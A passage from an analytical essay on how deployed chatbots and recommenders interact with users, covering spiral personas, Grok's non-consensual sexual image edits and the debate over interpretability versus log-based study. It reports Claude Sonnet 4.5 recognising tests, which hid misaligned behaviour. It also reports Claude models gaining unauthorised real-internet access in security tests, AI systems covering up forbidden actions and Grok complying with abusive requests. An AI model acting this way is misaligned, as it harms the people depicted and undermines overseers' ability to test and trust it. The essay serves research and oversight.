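Here h is the activations, v is the direction and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 3 and the position is 1, the formula adds two units of the direction. If the position is already above 3, it changes nothing. With this limit, the model no longer supported the delusion and answered more cautiously. The drift therefore probably contributed to the model's support for the delusion, which a transcript alone could not have shown. But this was a single case with a scripted user, so it does not show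 that a real person would have believed the delusion less.

Drift might also warn a company that a conversation is going wrong. However, the model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and less on its earlier position. This seems to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' finding that the chatbot's own replies had a persistent influence. But they measured the wording of messages, not activations, and a user's latest message is partly a response to the chatbot's earlier replies.

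Another possible warning sign is a model endorsing a claim that it internally represents as false, but this check may fail in the conversations where it is most needed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. At first, the model's activations represented the claim that it has no subjective experience as factual. By the end, they represented the opposite claim as factual, while basic science questions were little affected. A monitor with a fixed probe could therefore classify the model as truthful when what the model represents as factual had changed. Investigators would need to recheck the probe at different points in the conversation.

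Even a perfect record of the activations would cover only the chatbot's side of the conversation. It could help explain why the model called a theory brilliant at turn 80, but it would not show whether the user had slept that week, had been ill before or already held the belief. Medical records, dates and interviews with relatives could help answer those questions. In one of the 19 logs, the user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims, and the chatbot dismissed them. The researchers know the user had doubts only because the user typed them.

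## Requests and personas copied from user to user

Some users keep a chatbot character going by pasting a saved message into new conversations, as one person in Moore and colleagues' study did. If someone posts such a message online, a stranger who pastes it into a chatbot may get a similar character without the weeks of conversation that produced the original, and may then post the message for others. In 2025, characters that talked constantly about spirals spread partly in this way. Around New Year 2026, users of X copied one another in asking Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images.

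### Spiral personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts, and some on other websites, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had developed psychosis. Most of these users did not seem psychotic, but they had a kind of chatbot character in common, which Lopez calls a spiral persona. It claimed to have awakened, and it produced long mystical texts about spirals, recursion and its own awareness.

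In the typical case Lopez describes, a user reports in April 2025 that their ChatGPT has "awakened". In May they introduce it on Reddit with a manifesto it wrote. By June the two have a project, such as a forum or a campaign for AI rights, and by July the chatbot is writing almost everything the account posts. The timing varied a lot, and Lopez chose this order partly to make the story easier to follow.

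Two kinds of text carried the personas from chat to chat. "Seeds" are short prompts that evoke a character of this type, and "spores" are records of a particular character that let a user resume it later. Users fairly often took a persona to another company's model, and the chatbot often seems to have suggested the move. Some users also posted manifestos in the hope that future models would train on them. Such training would add a feedback loop.

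Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right sort of character. This suggests that the text can evoke the persona without a long shared history. But Lopez does not say how many seeds were tested, did not try ordinary prompts for comparison, and was the only judge of the results. For example, if four out of eight seeds had worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

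### Did an update start it?

Lopez found almost no spiral personas before January 2025, a small number over the next few months and a sharp increase from the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o. Lopez attributes the increase to an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, because the flattering update of late April came too late to explain it. The memory feature of 10 April also came too late, unless OpenAI had already been testing it widely. If the March update produced the version OpenAI restored a month later, the rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left the source of the personas in place.

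Copying could also have produced a sudden boom on Reddit without any update. If ten people had posted such personas in early January and the number had doubled every two weeks, there would have been about 80 in mid-February and 900 at the start of April.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same ordinary opening messages to the versions from before and after 27 March and counting how often each adopted the persona. It could also check its logs to see how many of the April cases began with a pasted seed. Lopez suspects that many models will play a spiral persona when a user tries to get one, but that GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce one unprompted. If so, GPT-4o's weights could explain how the personas first appeared, while the later cases on other models would depend much more on the text that users supplied.

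The survey cannot show how common any of this was. Lopez picked the accounts from people who posted in public, and nobody knows how many others had similar conversations and kept them private, or tried a seed and saw no effect. Lopez also lists factors that seemed to predict who was affected, including heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Because the survey had no comparison group, these factors may just describe the people who post on forums about awakened AI.

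### Parasites or sympathy

Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis, and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. In this view, the persona matters more than the model because most large models can sustain it once a user has adopted it. Lopez believes most spiral personas are parasitic, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but found many cases that seemed harmless.

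*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that compares the spread of personas to biological parasitism, argues that the parasite is a pattern of information that can pass between people and models, rather like a virus, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. Like a biological parasite, the pattern needs no intentions to spread, because texts that prompt people to repost them become common, whatever else they contain. A persona could therefore seem entirely kind and still belong to a pattern that harms the people who spread it.

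The essay predicted from this that a pattern that survives through long private relationships should tend to become milder, since a user in hospital cannot keep the relationship going. A pattern that spreads by mass posting can do more harm, because the user only has to stay well enough to post. The essay also predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, and said that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. A repeat of Lopez's survey could now check whether they do.

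A less sinister explanation is that users act from sympathy. Someone who believes that a character is conscious and may soon disappear has an obvious reason to save it and ask others for help. We don't normally call people hosts for passing on a petition they agree with. Lopez partly accepts this explanation, noting that campaigns for AI rights usually fit a value the user already holds. Lopez also offers to archive personas for people who have recognised that the relationship is unhealthy but still care about the character.

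Both explanations may be right, because people can repost a text out of sympathy while selection determines which texts become common. It would help to interview people who have since stopped reposting. Widespread regret among them would support the word "parasite", which would be hard to defend if most still stood by what they had posted.

One commenter on the essay suggests that training may be the cause. Vague spiritual language keeps some people talking for a very long time, so a model trained for engagement or approval could learn to steer those people towards it. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to treat 2% of its users differently in this way, but their experiment is not evidence that GPT-4o learned to do so. Checking would require OpenAI's reward data as well as the weights.

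### From one post to the next

Whether a prompt spreads depends on how many new posts each post leads to. A simple way to estimate this is

> new posts per post = viewers × share who try it × chance that it works × share of successes that people publish

If 1,000 people see a post, 1% of them try the prompt, it works half the time and a fifth of the successes appear online, the result is

> 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1

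Each post then replaces itself and the trend holds steady. If moderators halve the number of viewers, the result is 0.5, and after ten rounds 1,000 posts have dwindled to about one. If a popular account doubles the number of viewers, the result is 2, and a single post leads to 1,024 in the tenth round. (Real trends slow down sooner, because people see the same thing twice and lose interest.)

The weights affect the chance that the prompt works, and if a model never responded to the prompt, the result would be zero. Interpretability could help explain why a prompt works, for example by measuring how far it shifts a model's activations from its usual helpful manner. But the trend can die out one month and spread rapidly the next while the weights stay the same, because the other three factors depend on the audience and the platform.

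### Grok's image edits

Users who tag Grok on X can also ask it to alter a picture, and the result appears in the public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery on X* that making a fake sexual image and distributing it used to be separate steps, usually done with separate tools. Grok combined them, so every successful request produced a public image. In the example above, publishing every success instead of a fifth of them would mean that each post led to five others instead of one.

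Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reported these figures using data from an analytics company. The figures include images of every kind, but the Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. Even if all the earlier images had been sexualised, the number of sexualised images would have risen nearly sixfold.

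The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated the number of sexualised images at about three million. The Decoder includes the group's table in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 chosen at random, from 29 December to 8 January |
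| Who counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Method | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; people checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis; sexual positions, underwear, swimwear and sexual-looking fluids all counted |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

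The gap must come mostly from what each team counted, because sampling error is too small to explain it. With 20,000 random images, the CCDH's figure of 65% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The Times describes its own estimate as conservative, and the two results are compatible if many of the remaining images showed men, or women in swimwear that the Times's model did not classify as sexual.

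The figure for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined another 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January. A manual check of those in which people looked 18 or younger found 30 showing girls or young women in minimal clothing.

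A third estimate came from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with an average of 200,000 in the Times's estimate. None of these methods could establish whether the person pictured had consented.

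### Why the requests multiplied

Reports disagree about how the trend of using Grok to sexualise photos began. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, says that adult content creators first had Grok sexualise their own photos as publicity, and that other users then made the same requests about women who had never agreed to it. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* reports this account, but PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) says the trend began with famous people, including Elon Musk.

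The trend for Grok-made bikini pictures started before Musk shared one of himself on 31 December, the day the Times says interest surged. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X and found a successful request from 17 December, more from 27 December and hundreds by the 30th.

The two totals in the table also suggest that the rise began before Musk's post. The CCDH counted about 200,000 more images than the Times, over a period that started two days earlier. If the counts are comparable, Grok posted about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, more than half as many as the 311,762 the Times counted for the nine days before the post. This check is rough, since a 5% difference in how the two teams counted would account for the gap. Musk's post probably sped up the existing trend by showing the idea to a very large audience and presenting it as a joke.

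X had also made editing easier to find. Its mobile app had offered Grok edits since at least April 2025, but only in a menu that opened when users pressed and held an image, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). In late December, X added a visible button to its website, which Musk promoted on Christmas Day. X does not notify people when someone edits their pictures, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025).

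Users did not need the button to get the images the Times counted, because Grok's public account posted those images and users could request them by tagging it. Gizmodo reported that dozens of users were making similar requests in replies months earlier, in May 2025, and that the practice seemed to have become popular first in Kenya. The button may have mattered mainly because many more people learned from it that Grok could edit photographs.

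Public visibility probably best explains why the trend kept growing. In Bouchaud's sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those were under someone else's post. Anyone reading the replies to a woman's photo could therefore see the request and the result, and needed no other instructions to try the same thing. Futurism describes long threads that became more explicit as they went on, which suggests users were also trying to outdo one another.

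X tried to reduce this visibility, but only in one place. On 1 January it disabled the tab on Grok's profile that displayed all its images, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*. Grok's output peaked at just under 600,000 images a day, so at most 1.2 million of the 4.4 million can date from 31 December and 1 January. Grok therefore produced more than three million after X disabled the tab. Most people presumably saw the images in threads, where they remained public.

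All of these causes acted within about a week, so comparing the two nine-day periods cannot show how much each contributed to the increase. X could have learned more by hiding Grok's edited images from a random group of users, which would also have reduced their exposure to the harmful trend, and checking whether that group made fewer requests.

The spread also depended on Grok complying with users' requests. TechSpot reported an X spokesperson's statement that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as those who upload it. That rule is reasonable for users but does not explain why Grok complied. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

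### Could the model have changed?

A change in the model may have been part of the cause. After the reports of May 2025, Grok began refusing such requests, according to Digital Camera World. By December it was granting them again. In between, xAI may have retrained the model, replaced the part that makes images, or loosened a filter. Alternatively, users may have found requests that the refusals had never covered. TechSpot reported that xAI released a new image and video generator a few weeks after the wave, so the company had been working on image generation.

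In early January the Grok account posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the account mostly posts the chatbot's own output, and a chatbot may not have accurate information about its safeguards.

An increase in requests is much more likely than a change in the model to have caused most of the jump at the end of December. If the number of requests had stayed the same, Grok would have had to produce fourteen times as many images from them. Even if it granted every request after 31 December, it could have granted no more than 7% of them before. The Quint's search shows that Grok was already granting some of these requests two weeks earlier. X's head of product also reported record engagement in early January, which fits many more people making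 requests.

xAI's logs could settle the matter if they record each request, the version of the model and whether Grok complied. A steady rate of compliance through late December would mean that the increase came from users. If the rate had jumped, engineers could run the old and new versions on the same inputs to see whether the weights were responsible or a filter outside them.

With the weights, researchers could also investigate why Grok complied at all. Its activations might represent a photograph as showing a real person, or a child, without this information affecting whether it refuses. Or the model may not have recognised the danger. These faults need different fixes, and researchers cannot tell them apart by counting images.

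### After the restrictions

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), and the Times reported that this significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. The first measure limited who could request images but did not change how the model tended to respond. Neither measure applied to Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. If X, the app and the website all used the same model, training its weights to refuse would have protected people on all three.

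Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after both restrictions. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these for human review. The reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users said the picture showed themselves.

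The difference between 65% and 3% does not measure the effect of the restrictions, because the CCDH counted sexualised images of all kinds, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell.

The 1,526 cases in their data came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases and the nine most active for 20.3%. These figures probably understate repetition, since a random sample of conversations will catch some persistent users only once. By the period the data cover, X could have prevented a large share of the cases by suspending a small number of accounts, which it could have identified from its logs but not from Grok's weights.

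X might have noticed the danger earlier if it had assessed Grok as part of its platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to analyse the risks their services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission opened an investigation in early 2026, and its outcome was still pending in December.

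## What the cases share, and the dispute over interpretability

In all these cases, a system's outputs came back to affect it, whether as clicks, ratings, training examples, conversation history or other people's requests.

| Case | Where the loop ran | What changed before the harm | Evidence about the cause | What inspecting the model could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated recommenders | From clicks to retraining, and from repeated exposure to tastes | Click records and, in some models, tastes | Simulations with known users | Whether the ranking rule tends to run away |
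| X's feed, 2023 | From posts to the accounts people followed | Some users switched to the algorithmic feed | A randomised experiment and follow lists | Whether the ranker used political leaning |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | From users' ratings to retraining | Reward signals, then weights | OpenAI's review of its training changes, with no published test | How the new version produced flattery |
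| Chatbots trained on simulated ratings | From ratings to retraining | Weights | Controlled training runs | Which features pick out vulnerable users |
| ChatGPT's goblins | From rewarded answers to later training data | A reward signal, then weights | Logs sorted by personality and an audit of reward scores | Whether one feature produced the habit under every prompt |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | From public threads to Grok's context | Instructions in the context | Removing instructions and replaying threads | Why Grok followed the instructions so far |
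| Delusional conversations | From replies to the context and the user's beliefs | The conversation, and perhaps the user's health | Chat logs and replays, which leave the cause open | When the model drifts from its usual manner |
| Spiral personas | From posts to strangers' prompts | Copied prompts, and perhaps an update to GPT-4o | Dates of public posts, which leave the cause open | Why a short prompt evokes the persona |
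| Grok's image edits | From public images to other users' requests | Mainly the number of requests | Image counts and dates | Whether the model recognised real people and children |

The main difference between the cases is whether the loop altered the weights. It did in the cases of ChatGPT's flattery, the chatbots trained on simulated ratings and the goblin habit, so comparing the model before and after would reveal a change. Grok's posts and the long conversations didn't require the weights to change, and the surge in image requests probably didn't either. Recommenders can combine both kinds of loop, since a company may retrain the model on clicks while users' tastes are changing.

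This difference affects which repairs work. Deleting a block of text removed the immediate cause of Grok's posts, but retiring the Nerdy prompt could not remove the goblin habit, which was already in the weights. Restoring old weights has limits too. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, but that could not undo anything people had come to believe while using it.

None of the companies involved has reported finding the cause by inspecting weights or activations. This is only weak evidence against interpretability, because none of them has reported trying.

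### Explanations from social structure

Some explanations depend on facts even further outside the model than those found in logs and experiments. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some outputs need a "socio-structural" explanation, which refers to the institutions, rules and norms around the model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A for an original and thoughtful exam. The same exam would have earned a B if another student had written a better one, so a full explanation of her grade has to include the grading rule and the other students' work. Ranked feeds are similar. Only one post can come first, so a post's score explains its position only when compared with the other posts' scores.

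In another of their examples, a hiring model deducts 0.1 from a candidate's score for each year of a career gap. Among the applicants, 40% of the women have gaps, which average 2.5 years, and 10% of the men have gaps, which average one year. The average deductions are

> women: 0.40 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10
>
> men: 0.10 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Inspecting the model would reveal the 0.1, but the other numbers describe the applicants. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the difference between men and women to who is expected to look after children.

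Their main case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, and hospitals treated this as a measure of what the patient needed. But because Black patients had less access to care, they cost on average $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

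Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but next year the White patient's care will cost $10,000 and the Black patient's $8,200. The hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. Even if a model predicts both costs perfectly, the hospital will exclude the Black patient, who would qualify only after becoming ill enough to need over $800 more in care.

Anyone who inspected this model would find that it predicts cost accurately, but they could not tell from the weights why equally ill people cost different amounts. The weights would look the same if some patients had cost less because they received a cheaper treatment that worked just as well, not because they had gone without care. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of patients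 receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The repair is technical, since developers can train the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost. They could do this without any theory of racism once medical records had revealed the disparity. But the social explanation helps them avoid other bad substitutes for need. For example, the number of hospital visits also depends on access to care, so an algorithm that predicted visits would probably repeat the bias.

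Smart and Kasirzadeh concede that socio-structural explanations are not always useful and that they require expertise many engineers lack. Some are too broad to test. Social inequality affects every hospital, so citing it does not explain why one algorithm is biased and another is not. The healthcare explanation is convincing because it identifies a measurable gap in spending between equally ill patients and the training choice that turned this gap into a biased score.

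### The complex-systems critique

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticise the attempt to explain a model through its neurons and circuits. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argue that in systems with so many interacting parts, the useful regularities are usually at a higher level.

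Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the weights. If such a short description captured what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could probably have done the same work. A summary may keep the general pattern but lose the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

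They also cite the field's record. Saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on, but the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying a 70-billion-weight model and found components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

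The argument about length applies much more strongly to explaining a whole model than to explaining one behaviour. Researchers could show that a few attention heads help reverse a model's answer when a user expresses doubt, and they would not need to summarise everything else the model does. The warning about unusual cases still applies, because a mechanism found in ordinary conversations may not be the one operating in a harmful conversation.

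Hendrycks and Hiscott describe complexity inside the model, and their remedy also works at that level. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. The sycophancy directions and the Assistant Axis described earlier are close to this approach. The essay therefore does not argue for studying logs or users. The analogy could be extended to a chatbot and its millions of users, whose collective behaviour may also be easier to study through rates and counts, but that claim would need its own evidence.

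### Two defences of interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes an ambitious case for interpretability. He argues that developers grow models more than they build them, so they do not know in detail what they have made. Testing from outside is especially unreliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model may also deceive its testers. Amodei compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists.

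Amodei's long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably detect tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that users could exploit to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

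The problems Amodei lists are mostly dispositions, which are in the weights. X's follow lists and the copied image requests therefore don't count against the plan, but they show why most model problems shouldn't be confused with most harms. The 2027 goal now looks hard to meet. In the AuditBench comparison, even the most successful tool often missed the hidden behaviour, and it worked by prompting the model rather than reading its activations.

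Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and seven colleagues defend a more modest programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They write that a nearly complete account of a model still seems far out of reach and is not necessary for useful work. They recommend starting from a safety problem, finding a measurable version of it in today's models and trying the simplest methods first.

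Nanda and colleagues' leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's activations differed between a prompt describing a test and one describing a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This showed that the earlier result was misleading, even though the researchers understood little of what else was happening in the model. The 8% figure is uncertain because the subtraction can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues describe ruling these out as a core difficulty of such work.

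DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate technique that breaks activations into features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of course, Nanda says sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations. Simple probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who went further a few months earlier and put the field's returns at close to nothing.

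Nanda also sees interpretability as a way to investigate incidents. If a model put a security hole in important monitoring code, people would need "a rigorous case for what happened, why, and should we care". Investigators could build that case without looking inside the model, since Nanda and colleagues see little difference between planning a careful patching experiment and planning a careful prompt edit. xAI's removal of instructions from Grok's context would fit this approach. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called for a "portfolio" of methods.

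Nanda's position conflicts little with the study of deployed systems, but Nanda mostly investigates why a model behaved as it did in a particular context. Explaining why thousands of people sent Grok the same request at New Year requires studying the people who sent it.

### Traces of training in the weights

Defenders of inspection can point out that a loop that retrains a model leaves traces in its weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested 33 models that had been given extra training on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's at each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences across the samples.

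These differences revealed what the training was about. A model trained on the cake facts answered a request for a joke with baking instructions when the researchers added the differences to its activations. Compared with agents that could only talk to the models, an AI agent with access to the results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

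The traces can even include the order of training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model in six stages, then averaged its activations for material from each stage. The six averages lay along a straight line in the order the model had learned the material.

However, the first method requires both the original and the final model, and the researchers in the second study found their line using training stages they already knew. In the first study, mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data also removed most of the readable traces. A company's update usually combines many kinds of data, so one reward signal may be much harder to detect.

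The final weights may also fit more than one history. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights. Training usually adjusts the weights by the average of the changes that a small batch of examples would make. Suppose the two examples in one batch would change a weight by +3 and −1, and the two in another batch would change it by +2 and 0. The averages are

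> (3 − 1) / 2 = 1
>
> (2 + 0) / 2 = 1

so the weight ends up in the same place either way. Thudi and colleagues were studying how a company could prove that it had removed someone's data from a model. They concluded that auditors have to examine the training process, because the weights alone cannot prove it.

Thudi and colleagues considered a company that deliberately searches for matching batches. Two real training histories are very unlikely to produce identical weights by accident, so inspection can still show that some histories are much more probable than others. But two explanations may agree about the data and differ only in where it came from. The lopsided click counts in the urn example fit both a real preference and a run of early luck, and a chatbot that exploits vulnerable users may reflect either a badly chosen reward or sabotage. If a loop ran only through the context, the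 weights contain no trace of it.

### If the model had refused

Another objection is that a better model would have refused to write antisemitic posts or make sexual images of strangers, whatever its instructions and however many people asked. On this view, the weights are the real cause, and focusing on the instructions or the number of requests distracts from it.

The weights are one cause of the harm, since different weights could have prevented much of it, but there are other causes too. Suppose cars skid at a certain bend only when it rains. The rain explains why a crash happened on Tuesday, and the bend explains why it happened there instead of on the straight road nearby. The council can rebuild the bend but cannot stop the rain, so its engineers are right to concentrate on the bend. But if they studied only the bend, they could not explain why there were no crashes in a dry June.

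The objection is also much stronger for some harms than for others. Refusing helps when a single output is harmful, as a sexual image of a child is. But no single song recommendation is worth refusing, even if hundreds of similar ones gradually narrow someone's taste. There is also no obvious output to refuse when a chatbot strengthens a false belief by selecting true facts, as in Chandra and colleagues' model. To prevent such harms, developers need to know how people respond to a long series of outputs, which they can learn only by studying people.

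### Causes and excuses

Blaming deployment can also be convenient for a developer. xAI had a commercial reason to blame Grok's instructions, and X responded to the image requests by warning users of consequences for illegal content. The makers of the healthcare algorithm could have blamed unequal access to care, which they did not create.

Developers often make the important deployment decisions. xAI's code update put the old instructions back into Grok's context, X added the visible edit button, and OpenAI released its flattering update after some of its staff said the model seemed off. People also chose cost as the quantity to predict. Blaming the weights can also be an excuse if it makes a manager's decision look like a mysterious property of a neural network. Responsibility is harder to settle when one company trains the model and another writes the instructions, because each can blame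 the other.

Since several factors were usually necessary for the harm, anyone who calls one of them "the cause" should say what the explanation is for. For an engineer trying to stop Grok's posts that day, the instructions were the useful explanation. A business that wants to build a product on Grok needs to know how it behaves under many different instructions, so the model's disposition matters more. A court may want to know who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it at a reasonable cost. Stating the purpose makes it harder for a company to answer an easier question than the one people asked, though it doesn't decide who is to blame.

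### What outside observation misses

Logs and tests can miss a disposition that rarely affects behaviour, such as the simulated therapy chatbot's habit of encouraging only vulnerable users. Investigators can also leave relevant records out of a search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other cases as serious.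 Searching more transcripts was enough to find the fourth incident, so this example supports keeping and searching complete records more than it supports inspecting activations.

The case for inspecting a model's internals is stronger when the model may be concealing something. Running ten times as many of the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have given the same reassuring result, because the model could recognise them as tests. A model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which AI systems tried to cover up forbidden actions. When Amodei wrote in 2025, there was no solid evidence of models deceiving people outside artificial experiments.

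Tools that inspect a model's internals also need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not directly reward their tool for faithful descriptions during training, so they checked its findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

Inspection can also begin before a company releases a model, when nobody has been harmed and no logs of real use exist. But investigators may later need such logs to find the inputs that activate a disposition.

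## Methods for studying the whole deployed system

Researchers cannot tell from logs alone what would have happened under other conditions, so they combine logs with several other methods, each with its own access requirements.

| Method | Question it can answer | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of production logs | What happens in real use, and how often? | Conversations, or summaries of them |
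| Replaying conversations | How would a new model answer the same messages? | Past conversations and the new model |
| Staged release with a comparison group | What does a change do to users over months? | Control over which version people get |
| Independent field experiment | What does a chatbot or feed do to people, if the company won't test it? | Volunteers, and often a chatbot the researchers run themselves |
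| Data donation | What happened to particular people? | Users willing to share their records |
| Incident investigation | Why did this harm happen, and what could have stopped it? | Logs, settings, old model versions and staff |

### Analysing conversations without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's system for finding patterns in how people use Claude across millions of chats, without the company's staff reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) explains the system's stages. A small language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards the small ones, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model writes a short summary of each remaining cluster, and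 another model checks the summaries for private information.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups run their own studies in spring 2026 with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. An Oxford group found that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in the same conversations as users' pushback, though either could have provoked the other.

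The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use. The rating scale can also matter. The Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), reports replacing some five-point scales with six-point ones to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle score.

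Anthropic could check the studies for accuracy and for private, confidential or dangerous information, but otherwise had no say in the findings. It altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study.

Removing names does not guarantee privacy. Annamalai and colleagues ran a copy of Clio on invented medical chats and showed that someone could make the summaries reveal another user's illness by planting conversations in the data. Auditors from Imperial College London tested the data from Anthropic's pilot and could not identify anyone, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out their attack. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines a different risk, that a language model could infer users' demographic traits from chats without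 names.

Clio analyses each conversation separately, so it could count conversations in which a chatbot endorses a delusion but could not track how one person's belief grows over several months.

### How many conversations are enough?

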